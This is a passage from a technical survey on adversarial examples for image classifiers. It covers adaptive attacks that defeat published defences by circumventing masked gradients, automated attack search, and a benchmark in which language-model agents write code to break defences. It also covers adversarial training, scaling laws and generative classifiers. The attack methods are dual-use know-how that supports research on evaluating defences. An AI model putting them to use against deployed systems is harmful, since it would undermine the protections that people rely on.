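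Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technique for any of their attacks. Many of the developers had reused an adaptive attack designed against an earlier defence, without working out what their own defence required. Tramèr and colleagues instead began by looking for a likely weakness in each defence's paper and code. Their attacks were simpler than the developers' own, and as close as possible to plain gradient descent.

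Sometimes an attack only had to include the whole defence. One of the thirteen defences compresses an image before classifying it, to resist an attacker who changes a small number of pixels. Its developers tested it on perturbations computed for the undefended classifier. They reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. The compression step had usable gradients, and an attack on the compression and the classifier together needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a network with no defence.

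When a defence is more complicated, the attacker first has to find the component that makes attacks fail. One defence combines many networks, each trained to answer a different yes-or-no question about the image, and picks the class whose pattern of answers fits best. Its developers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget and almost 40% at a budget of 0.5. Their attack must have been failing, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into a uniform grey square. Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to a chain of exponentials and logarithms after the networks that made the gradients unstable. They removed the chain from the attack and used a loss better suited to what remained, which brought accuracy below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, from five random starting points each.

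The choice of loss can determine whether an attack works. A good loss is consistent, meaning that a higher value brings the attacker closer to success. Cross-entropy is not consistent against a defence meant to detect adversarial images by adding random noise and checking whether the class scores shift unusually. PGD on the cross-entropy makes the network extremely confident in the wrong label. The detector picks up on that excess confidence, so a better optimiser would only make the attack easier to detect.

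Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary image x_t from another class and looked for a perturbed image x′ that minimises

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

where z is the list of class scores. An image that reaches this goal gets the wrong label with a normal degree of confidence. The developers had claimed that their detector caught 71.4% of attacks at a budget of 8/255. It caught 17% of these in one configuration and 10% in another, and none once the attackers also averaged over the noise.

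A new training objective can also weaken an attack without making the classifier robust. One of the thirteen defences replaces cross-entropy in training with the distance between the network's internal features and a fixed centre for each class, and it classifies an image by the nearest centre. Its developers treated the negative distances as scores and attacked the cross-entropy computed from them. The top score tended to be near 0 and the others near −200, and a gap that wide makes cross-entropy hard to optimise. Dividing the scores by a large constant lowered accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%, a sign of gradient masking. When the attackers minimised the distance to each wrong centre directly, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

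### k-Winners-Take-All

The remaining choice is how to optimise the loss, and it was decisive against a defence that masks gradients on purpose. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposes a replacement for the ReLU. A ReLU treats each neuron separately, whereas the k-Winners-Take-All function, or k-WTA, compares all the outputs of a layer, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero:

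φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise.

The number k is a fixed fraction γ of the layer's size, so with γ = 0.1 a layer of 1,000 outputs keeps 100.

Suppose a layer has four outputs, 0.90, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.20, and k is 2. The function keeps 0.90 and 0.52 and sets the other two to 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 0.53, the function keeps the third instead of the second. The function's second value then falls from 0.52 to 0 and its third rises from 0 to 0.53, so a change of 0.02 has become two changes of more than 0.5. The gradient at the original image doesn't reflect this swap, because it describes only how the selected outputs change while they stay selected. In a deep network, such swaps happen in many layers.

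The developers tested the defence with PGD and other gradient attacks, using 20 to 40 steps. They also tried transfer attacks from an independently trained copy, which they considered the strongest attack available without the gradient. They claimed 13.1% accuracy for a normally trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and γ = 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues object that transfer attacks are often weak, because two networks of the same design can differ greatly internally. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) adds that the developers had not considered an attacker who has the training data and can query the network.

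Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated widely with no steady trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then moved an image in small steps in a random direction and plotted the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score. The plot showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even though the largest change to the image was only 0.1% of the colour range. Each gradient was correct only within its own flat stretch, so it could not guide the attack beyond that stretch.

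The remedy was to measure the slope over a wider region. At every step, the attackers drew 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, in pairs of opposite sign, and averaged the gradients of the loss at the perturbed images. After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. (Their formula averages gradients, but their text describes estimating the slope from differences between loss values, which would also register the jumps.)

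This comes to two million gradient computations per image, compared with at most 40 in a single run of the developers' PGD attack. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that the computation an attack needs should not count in a defence's favour, since making an attack slower doesn't make the classifier more robust. The result for the adversarially trained network is more informative, because adversarial training with an ordinary ReLU leaves far more than 0.16%. The likely reason, as with thermometer encoding, is that the masked gradients weakened the attack used in training, so the network was never trained on the perturbations that later defeated it.

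Tramèr and colleagues used their thirteen attacks to test whether each defence had been adequately evaluated, and they explicitly do not claim that the underlying ideas have no merit. Some version of a technique might still improve robustness, but its developers would need to test it against a strong adaptive attack to show this. k-WTA's attempt to gain robustness by destroying gradients failed, but other ways of making neurons compete may behave differently.

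### How far programs can build these attacks

Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. They were referring to designing the attack, since computers have always searched for the perturbation. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best way to break most image defences was for a person to write some code and let it run.

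*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) automates part of the design of attacks. Experts keep combining the same elements, so the paper introduces a tool, Adaptive AutoAttack (A³), that searches through the combinations. It first tries removing layers or replacing their slopes with those of a stand-in, as in BPDA. It then tries many attack algorithms, losses and settings on a small set of images, keeps the best quarter, and tests those on more images, until one attack is left. It repeats the search on the images where that attack failed, building up a sequence of attacks.

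Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks by Croce and Hein, on 24 defended networks. A³ found 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more adversarial examples for ten of them and did about as well on the rest. Five of the networks were leading entries on RobustBench that relied on improved adversarial training, and on these the two tools differed by at most 0.08 points. That is mild evidence that the figures for adversarial training are sound, although all the attacks A³ found for these networks were variants of one already in AutoAttack.

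Yao and colleagues also compared the tool with attacks that experts designed by hand for three defences. The figures show robust accuracy, adjusted for defences that can reject an image.

| Defence | AutoAttack | A³ | Attack by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
| Detector by Hu and colleagues | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

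For k-WTA, Yao and colleagues had removed the method behind the successful manual attack from the tool's library, so A³ had to find a different method. Its result also depended heavily on the time allowed. On an adversarially trained k-WTA network at the smaller perturbation budget of 4/255, A³ with its normal time limit reduced accuracy to 63.56%, only slightly below AutoAttack's 64.91%. With 30 seconds per image for each attack, it reduced accuracy to 17.70%. Yao and colleagues say that their library is incomplete and that experts will still have to invent new kinds of attack.

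Language models can write attack code without relying on a fixed library. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can break published defences on their own. The researchers narrowed over 600,000 preprints to 211 varied defences with public code, and got those from 46 papers to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. A language model that can run code and read the results, called an agent, receives the defence's code and 1,000 images to perturb. It succeeds if accuracy falls below half of its original value, a much easier target than the near-zero accuracy that human attackers usually reach.

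General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that follows an expert's usual steps: get the defence running, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, then iterate. With the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 11 of the 51 real implementations (21%) and 13 of the 24 exercises (54%). With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke more of the exercises (75%) but fewer of the real implementations (13%).

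Software problems partly explain the low score on real code. Of the 40 implementations that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to break, it failed on 20 at the first step, before any attack had begun, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the programming library TensorFlow. But the agents also failed at the part that requires insight. In one case, the model replaced a step that had no gradient with a made-up one that just added up the pixels. When a defence's obfuscated gradients pointed in useless directions, the model never found the right fix.

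Newer models did better within months. In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that their best ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Results for 2026 models are harder to find. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an AI agent discovered new attack algorithms that outperform existing ones, but against language models rather than image classifiers.

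The 2020 claim was too strong if taken literally. Tramèr and colleagues themselves broke all thirteen defences with well-known tools, and choosing among known tools is work that a search program or an agent can take over. They were right that no fixed recipe is enough, as the 50-point gap between AutoAttack and A³ on one defence confirms. A failed automated attack is still weak evidence of robustness, especially for a defence that works in a new way.

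## Training on worst-case images

In adversarial training, a network learns from images that an attack has already altered to fool it. The two defences whose claimed accuracy Athalye and colleagues could not reduce both used this method, and every network near the top of RobustBench now uses some form of it. It is the clearest evidence that changing the training objective can make a classifier more robust, although much of the later progress came from larger networks and more images.

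### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is an attack on one image, and the outer minimum is training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program estimates it with PGD:

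1. Take a batch of training images, typically one or two thousand, with their correct labels.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD on every image. The usual setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights slightly to lower it.
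5. Discard the perturbations, take the next batch, and attack the updated network.

Step 4 treats each perturbation as a constant, even though it depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the perturbation that maximizes it. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem supports the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

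Since the loop produces new training images, it may look like a way of adding data. A linear classifier shows why it is really a change of objective. Let the labels y be +1 and −1, and let s be the score. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers y·s by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the worst-case cross-entropy is

log(1 + exp(−y·s + ε·Σ|wᵢ|)).

A program can minimise this formula on the original images without creating any adversarial examples. In the invented example with one strong coordinate and 3,000 weak ones, the term ε·Σ|wᵢ| drives the weak weights to zero. Deep networks have no such formula, so the program has to generate attacked images to estimate the same quantity. These are altered copies of the original images, and they change whenever the weights do, so a fixed collection would train the network only against attacks on an earlier version of itself.

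### TRADES

A classifier can mislabel an attacked image for two reasons. It may have been wrong about the original, or the perturbation may have changed a correct label. The min-max objective combines both failures in one number. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated them in an objective called TRADES, which minimises the average of

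L(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. In the second term, p(x) is the list of class probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far those probabilities move under attack. It is the sum over classes of p(x)·log(p(x)/p(x + δ)), which is zero when the two lists are the same.

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 under attack. The first term is −log 0.9 = 0.11, and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 5, a common setting, the second term is 1.13, so most of the loss comes from sensitivity to the perturbation. If the network instead gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 both before and after the attack, the first term is 1.20 and the second is zero, because the network misclassifies the image but the perturbation doesn't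 cause the error.

A larger β favours stable predictions over correct ones. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) reports the usual result for a different objective with a similar trade-off parameter. Raising the parameter increased robust accuracy and decreased clean accuracy in networks of two sizes. The second term of TRADES does not use the label y, so researchers can compute it on unlabelled photographs.

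### Scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table shows how RobustBench scores for CIFAR-10 rose at a budget of 8/255. The years show when the work appeared.

| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2017 | Min-max objective | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Adversarial training with extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
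| 2020 | Larger network and extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 network still led the list in April 2026. The second-place entry adds a filtering step to the same network. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record, but an attack using BPDA reduced its score to 73.10%, below that of the network without the filter.

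On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, an ordinary network again scores zero. The model tables of Croce and colleagues list scores of 29.22% for an adversarially trained network from 2019, 38.14% for one from 2020 and 47.60% for one from 2022. Two large networks first described in 2023 reached 59.56% and 59.68%, and the second was still the highest entry in May 2026. The tables include only submitted models, so a better one may exist.

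### Where the gains came from

Most record-setting papers changed several things at once, but comparing entries that differ in only one or two respects gives a rough idea of what each change contributed. Most of these entries use a network design called WideResNet. The numbers in its name are the depth and width, so WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic version.

| Change | Network | Robust accuracy before | After |
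|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max objective to TRADES | 34-10 | 44.04% | 53.08% |
| Larger network, no extra images | 34-20 to 70-16 | 56.82% | 57.14% |
| Larger network, with extra photographs | 28-10 to 70-16 | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| Extra photographs | 70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% |
| 1 million to 20 million synthetic images | 28-10 | 63.96% | 67.31% |
| Redesigned layers | 70-16 | 70.69% | 71.07% |

The TRADES objective probably accounts for only part of the nine-point gain. Adversarially trained networks suffer from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls late in training while the training loss keeps improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that stopping earlier let the plain min-max objective match most later improvements. Their network scores 53.42%, slightly above the TRADES network, but it is also wider.

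Adding extra photographs raised robust accuracy by almost nine points with the same network, and raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. Using a larger network helped much more when those photographs were included in training. Network size matters a great deal on ImageNet, which has far more images to begin with. Within one family of networks trained in a single 2023 project, robust accuracy rose from 49.46% for the smallest to 57.70% for the largest.

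Synthetic images later replaced extra photographs. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated them with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image. They reached 67.31% accuracy under attack with a WideResNet-28-10 network and 20 million images. A 2021 project reached 63.38% with a network of the same size and 100 million images from an older diffusion model. Better images probably contributed to the gain, but so may differences in how the two projects trained their networks.

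Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, suspect that picture quality may not be the main reason synthetic images help. They cite an earlier finding that such images are easier to classify than real ones. They also note that Wang and colleagues trained the diffusion model without additional photographs. The synthetic images therefore contain only information that the diffusion model learned from the original training set. Whether using them counts as adding data or as a better way of learning from the same data is partly a matter of definition.

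All the networks trained on extra images also had adversarial training, so these comparisons do not show that extra images can replace it. The ordinary network on the leaderboard has no robust accuracy.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

If scores rise with more images and larger networks, enough of both might solve the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly scores rise with scale. In more than 200 runs, they trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They also varied the quality of the images, measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures. Their FIDs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54, and a perfect generator would have an FID of 0.

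They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the TRADES loss on test images from the number of weights N, the number of training images D, and the FID. For a perfect generator it is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48.

Because the exponents are small, progress requires large increases in computation. Doubling the number of weights reduces the first term by only 15%, and doubling the number of images reduces the second by about the same percentage. Halving both terms would take a network 18 times as large and 20 times as many images. Since computation grows with the product of network size and number of images, it would increase by a factor of more than 350.

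The constant 0.48 would remain even with an infinite network and infinite data. To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

A loss of 0.48 gives a predicted ceiling of about 90%. With images from the best generator available, the loss constant rises to about 0.56, and the same line gives a ceiling of 84%.

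The formula also indicated that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the computation spent on training it. With the same computation, a network with 79 million weights trained on more images reached 71.59%, compared with the record holder's 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained the network that reached 73.71%, which has 366 million weights. They used 500 million images, drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic ones, and mixed in one real photograph for every seven synthetic images. Another of their networks, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%.

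The law also predicted the losses for two sets of images left out of the fit, and two other versions of the formula gave similar results. The ceiling is much less certain than these predictions. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. Their largest run used a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates across nearly nine powers of ten. It also assumes WideResNets trained with TRADES, and a different architecture or objective could follow a different curve. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that further progress depends on better algorithms and architectures rather than scale alone.

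### Attacked images that people also mislabel

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some attacked images have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 each labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the original versions.

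The people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower than on the originals, and each person's fell by at least 21%. Assuming they would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, which is close to the ceiling in the scaling law. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the 2,629 correctly, which would give it 85.31% overall under the same assumption.

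Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong class, because the attack had added features of another animal or object. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. On images this small, a perturbation of 8/255 can therefore make the original label incorrect.

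Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. This correction can only raise the network's score, because nobody inspected the attacked images it had labelled correctly, and some of those may be just as unclear.

The study was small, and its participants knew its purpose. The figure of 90.46% is an estimated upper limit on human robustness, because the attack targeted the network, not people. It may be close to the scaling law's ceiling partly by luck, because the ceiling describes a hypothetical, far more robust network, and attacks on that network would produce different images. Earlier experiments found that perturbations computed on robust networks fool people more easily than those computed on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images could grow as classifiers improve.

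The problem may affect training too. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that the ten-step training attack had turned into something between a horse and a dog. The training program still labeled it "horse", so adversarial training sometimes trains a network on labels that no longer fit the images.

### Using a diffusion model's internal values

Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model only for the images it produces. Huang and colleagues also use the values that it computes internally while removing noise. Such a list of internal values is called a representation, and a classifier has one too. Huang and colleagues add a term to the objective that pulls the classifier's representation of an attacked image towards the diffusion model's representation of the original:

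total loss = adversarial training loss − λ · cos( g(h(x + δ)), d(x + noise, y) ).

Here h is the classifier's representation and d is the diffusion model's. The diffusion model computes d from the original image with a little noise added, and also from the image's label if the model accepts one. The small network g translates from one representation to the other. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and λ, which sets how strongly training favors this alignment, is 1.2. The diffusion model stays fixed during training, and the finished classifier needs neither it nor g. Classification therefore involves no randomness, so AutoAttack is a suitable test.

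All the networks in this table had adversarial training, and the last four also had synthetic images.

| Network and synthetic images | Clean accuracy, without and with alignment | Robust accuracy, without and with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, none | 84.62%, 89.18% | 55.27%, 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | 92.44%, 93.17% | 67.31%, 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer, 50 million | 94.35%, 95.13% | 71.31%, 72.03% |
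| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B, 4 million | 74.40%, 76.30% | 54.34%, 56.42% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer, 4 million | 74.67%, 76.86% | 54.88%, 55.53% |

Clean and robust accuracy both improved in every comparison, which is unusual for a method that raises robustness. But the gains in robust accuracy are modest, and the best result on CIFAR-10 is still below the 2024 record. For WideResNets, the gain shrank from 2.4 points without synthetic images to 0.6 points with 20 million of them. The gain from a revised TRADES penalty fell similarly in the same comparison, from 1.9 points to 0.4. Synthetic images seem to provide some of the improvement that a better training objective would otherwise add.

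With 1 million synthetic images, a network trained with alignment reached 64.09% after 400 training passes. Without alignment, the network reached 63.35% after 400 passes and 63.96% after 800. The alignment term helped about as much as doubling the training time, and it made training only 4% slower on CIFAR-10.

Several ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method, test whether the benefit comes from the diffusion model itself. The model is trained on noisy images, and that alone might explain the benefit. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a network of the same structure to classify equally noisy images, and used its representation as the target. Robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, lower than with no alignment. In this experiment, at least, learning to remove noise gave a better target than learning to classify noisy images.

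They also tried three networks that had learned from images without removing noise: DINOv3, MAE and CLIP. On ImageNet, training collapsed within a few passes for all three, even with λ reduced to 0.1. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator not adapted to CIFAR-10, gave 63.60%, only slightly better than no alignment. Turning the diffusion model into a classifier and training it adversarially gave 55.76% without synthetic images, compared with 57.71% for the aligned WideResNet, and each pass took 35% longer.

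The diffusion model's representation is not robust enough to use as it stands. When Huang and colleagues put a simple linear classifier on top of it, the result withstood very small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but it was not competitive at 8/255. An earlier project had reported 46.0% accuracy under attack for a similar design that added random noise to each image. Huang and colleagues reduced that to 17.3% with an expectation-over-transformation (EOT) attack.

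### What adversarial training costs

Bartoldson and colleagues measure the extra computation in forward passes, each of which takes an image through the network once. An ordinary training step takes as much computation as about three forward passes, because computing the gradient for the weights takes twice as long as the forward pass. A PGD step needs only the gradient for the image, so it takes two, and ten steps take 20. TRADES adds one pass to get the probabilities for the original image, and six to update the weights using both the original and the altered image. The total is 27, or nine times as much as ordinary training. The record CIFAR-10 network took over 10²¹ operations to train. By their rule of thumb, a language model with 7 billion weights takes about 4 × 10²², only thirty or forty times as much, even though the CIFAR-10 network just sorts tiny images into ten classes.

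The simplest way to save computation is to use a weaker attack during training. *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) replaced PGD with a single gradient-sign step from a random starting point, and its small network scores 43.21% on RobustBench, almost as high as the original network of Mądry and colleagues. But one-step training can abruptly overfit to the training attack, when the network learns to resist the single step by distorting its gradients. Its accuracy under that attack stays high while its accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, so detecting the failure requires testing with a stronger attack.

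Training with ten-step PGD seems to avoid the worst of this. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy under AutoAttack is usually only about one percentage point lower than under a 40-step PGD attack.

The first robust network on the leaderboard lost almost eight points of clean accuracy relative to the ordinary network, while the 2024 record holder lost 1.1. The comparison understates the record holder's loss, because that network is much larger than the ordinary one and was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, so some trade-off between accuracy and robustness remains. One entry combines a robust network with a more accurate one and reaches 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy.

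The most serious limitation is that the protection is strongest against the kind of perturbation used in training. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of WideResNet-70-16, one against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 and the other against ℓ2 perturbations of 0.5. Under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, the first has a robust accuracy of 69.78% (Huang and colleagues) and the second 84.97% (Croce and colleagues). An ℓ2 attack can concentrate its changes on part of the image. If a perturbation of length 0.5 is spread evenly over 100 colour values, it changes each by almost 13/255, which exceeds the 8/255 limit used in ℓ∞ training.

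Better robustness to ℓ∞ attacks does not always bring better robustness to ℓ2 attacks. The network with redesigned layers scored 0.4 points higher than the ordinary WideResNet-70-16 against ℓ∞ attacks but 1.1 points lower against ℓ2 attacks. On ImageNet, synthetic images raised a vision transformer's ℓ∞ score from 51.62% to 54.88% but lowered its score against ℓ2 perturbations of size 2.0 from 53.26% to 50.75%. Alignment with the diffusion model raised that ℓ2 score to 55.81%. On CIFAR-10, alignment improved ℓ2 scores more than ℓ∞ scores in most settings, even though the training attack was the same.

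Adversarial training can improve a network's average accuracy on images corrupted without an attacker, but it can also make the network much less accurate in fog. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, including noise and blur, the ordinary network's accuracy was 73.46%, compared with 82.82% for the best ℓ∞-trained network in their table.

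## Classifiers that model how images are distributed

Adversarial training protects best against the kind of perturbation used in training. Generative classifiers also change the training objective, but they don't require attacks. Ordinary classifiers are discriminative, meaning they are trained to fit p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. They can distinguish trucks from the other nine classes without modeling what trucks look like in general. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the distribution of images within each class, and derives the label from that.

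### From densities to a label

A generative model of class y gives every possible image x a density p(x|y), which is high for images typical of the class. Bayes' rule turns these densities into label probabilities:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x|c) · p(c) over all classes c.

Here p(y) is the share of images that belong to class y. If all classes are equally common, as in CIFAR-10, the most probable label is the class with the highest p(x|y), because p(x) is the same for every label.

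Programs work with the logarithms of the densities. Suppose log p(x|cat) is −7,000, log p(x|dog) is −7,005, and the other classes are much lower. The image is then e⁵, or about 148, times as likely under "cat" as under "dog", which makes the probability of "cat" 99.3%. The label depends only on the difference of 5. The value −7,000 is a separate indication of how typical the image is of cats, and a discriminative classifier trained in the ordinary way has no reliable equivalent.

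### The off-manifold conjecture

Only a tiny fraction of all possible lists of 3,072 colour values look like photographs. Researchers picture these realistic lists as forming a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all lists. According to the off-manifold conjecture, adversarial examples lie away from this surface. If so, an accurate density model should assign an adversarial example a low probability under every class, including the class it is mistaken for, and a program could reject the image instead of labelling it.

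Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, illustrate the argument with an image of a cat that an attack has altered so that a classifier labels it "dog". Either the altered image is ambiguous, or a perfect generative model would give it an unusually low density as a dog. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, mention another reason for optimism. A discriminative network can ignore anything it doesn't need to choose a label, but a generative model has to account for the whole image, which might make it harder to fool.

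### What an exact model would do

The invented data with one strong coordinate and 3,000 weak ones provide a test of this argument, because their densities are known exactly. With class means yμᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ,

log p(x|y) = constant − ½ · Σ (xᵢ − yμᵢ)² / σᵢ².

Subtracting the value for class −1 from the value for class +1 cancels the squared terms and leaves

log p(x|+1) − log p(x|−1) = 2 · Σ xᵢμᵢ / σᵢ².

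This is twice the score of the all-coordinate rule, so the exact generative classifier gives the same labels as that rule. Its accuracy is also 99.5% on clean inputs and 62% under attack at ε = 16/255. Knowing the distribution perfectly adds no robustness here. Bayes' rule gives the most accurate labels for inputs drawn from the distribution, but this guarantee doesn't cover inputs that an attacker has changed.

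Rejecting improbable inputs hardly helps either. The sum in the first formula is the squared distance from the class centre, with each coordinate measured in standard deviations. For genuine members of a class, this sum averages 3,001, one for each coordinate, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 3,001), or about 77. If an attacker takes an input from class +1 and shifts every coordinate by 16/255 towards class −1, its squared distance from the centre of class −1 averages 3,016, only about 15 more than the average for genuine members of that class. A threshold that rejects 5% of genuine inputs would reject about 7% of the attacked ones.

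Nearly all of that 15 comes from the strong coordinate, which averages 0.937 after the attack, almost four standard deviations from the −1 expected in class −1. A test of this coordinate alone would detect most of the attacks, but the likelihood also includes the random variation of 3,000 other coordinates, which makes the attacks harder to detect. Designing the better test would require knowing in advance which coordinate to check.

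The example shows that even a perfect density model doesn't guarantee robustness. Photographs may not behave like the data in the example, so the result doesn't prove that generative classifiers of images must fail.

### The deep Bayes classifier

The best-known generative classifier, naive Bayes, treats all the values in an input as independent within each class, which describes images poorly. Li and her co-authors replaced it with a variational autoencoder (VAE). In a VAE, an encoder network maps the image to a normal distribution, from which the program draws a short list of numbers, the latent vector z. A decoder network then approximately reconstructs the image from z. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-density of the data.

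They called the result deep Bayes and compared four generative versions with three discriminative ones. The version that was generally the most robust, GBZ, assumes that the latent vector determines both the image and the label:

p(x, z, y) = p(z) · p(y|z) · p(x|z).

To score one candidate label, the program works as follows:

1. Give the encoder the image and the candidate label, and draw ten latent vectors from the distribution it returns.
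2. For each latent vector, use one decoder to reconstruct the image and another to predict the label.
3. Add up four terms: the negative squared error of the reconstruction, the negative cross-entropy of the predicted label, the log-density of z under the prior p(z), and minus its log-density under the encoder's distribution.
4. Average the exponentials of the ten totals and take the logarithm.

The program repeats this for every class and picks the highest score. Li and colleagues also proposed three ways to reject suspicious inputs. One rejects an image if its overall density p(x) is too low, and another if the joint density of the image and its predicted label is too low. The third compares the image's class probabilities with the average probabilities for training images of the predicted class, and rejects the image if the KL divergence between them is too large. Li and colleagues set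 each threshold to reject 5% of clean training images.

All the versions labelled over 98% of unmodified MNIST digits correctly. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, two fully generative versions labelled fewer than 50% of the unmodified images correctly. PixelCNN++, a much deeper generative model of another type, reached 72.4%. Li and colleagues therefore used a simpler task, telling airplanes from frogs, to test robustness to attacks on natural images. They used the 1,577 test images that every model in the comparison had labelled correctly. The table gives the accuracy of GBZ under ℓ∞ attack.

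| Attack | MNIST, ε up to 0.3 | Airplanes and frogs, ε up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 30.8% | 65.6% |
| Gradient attack with momentum | 5.0% | 37.6% |
| Transfer, using the model's output probabilities | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Transfer, using only the labels it returns | 66.8% | 79.5% |

The figures for airplanes and frogs look strong because a budget of 0.1 is about three times the usual one for CIFAR-10. But the density-based rejection tests missed attacks of that size, even though the distortion was visible. Li and colleagues suspected that squared error per pixel poorly measures how natural an image looks.

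They also checked for gradient masking. The transfer attacks and a query-based attack that estimated gradients from the scores both did worse than the white-box attacks. They concluded that masking was unlikely to explain the robustness.

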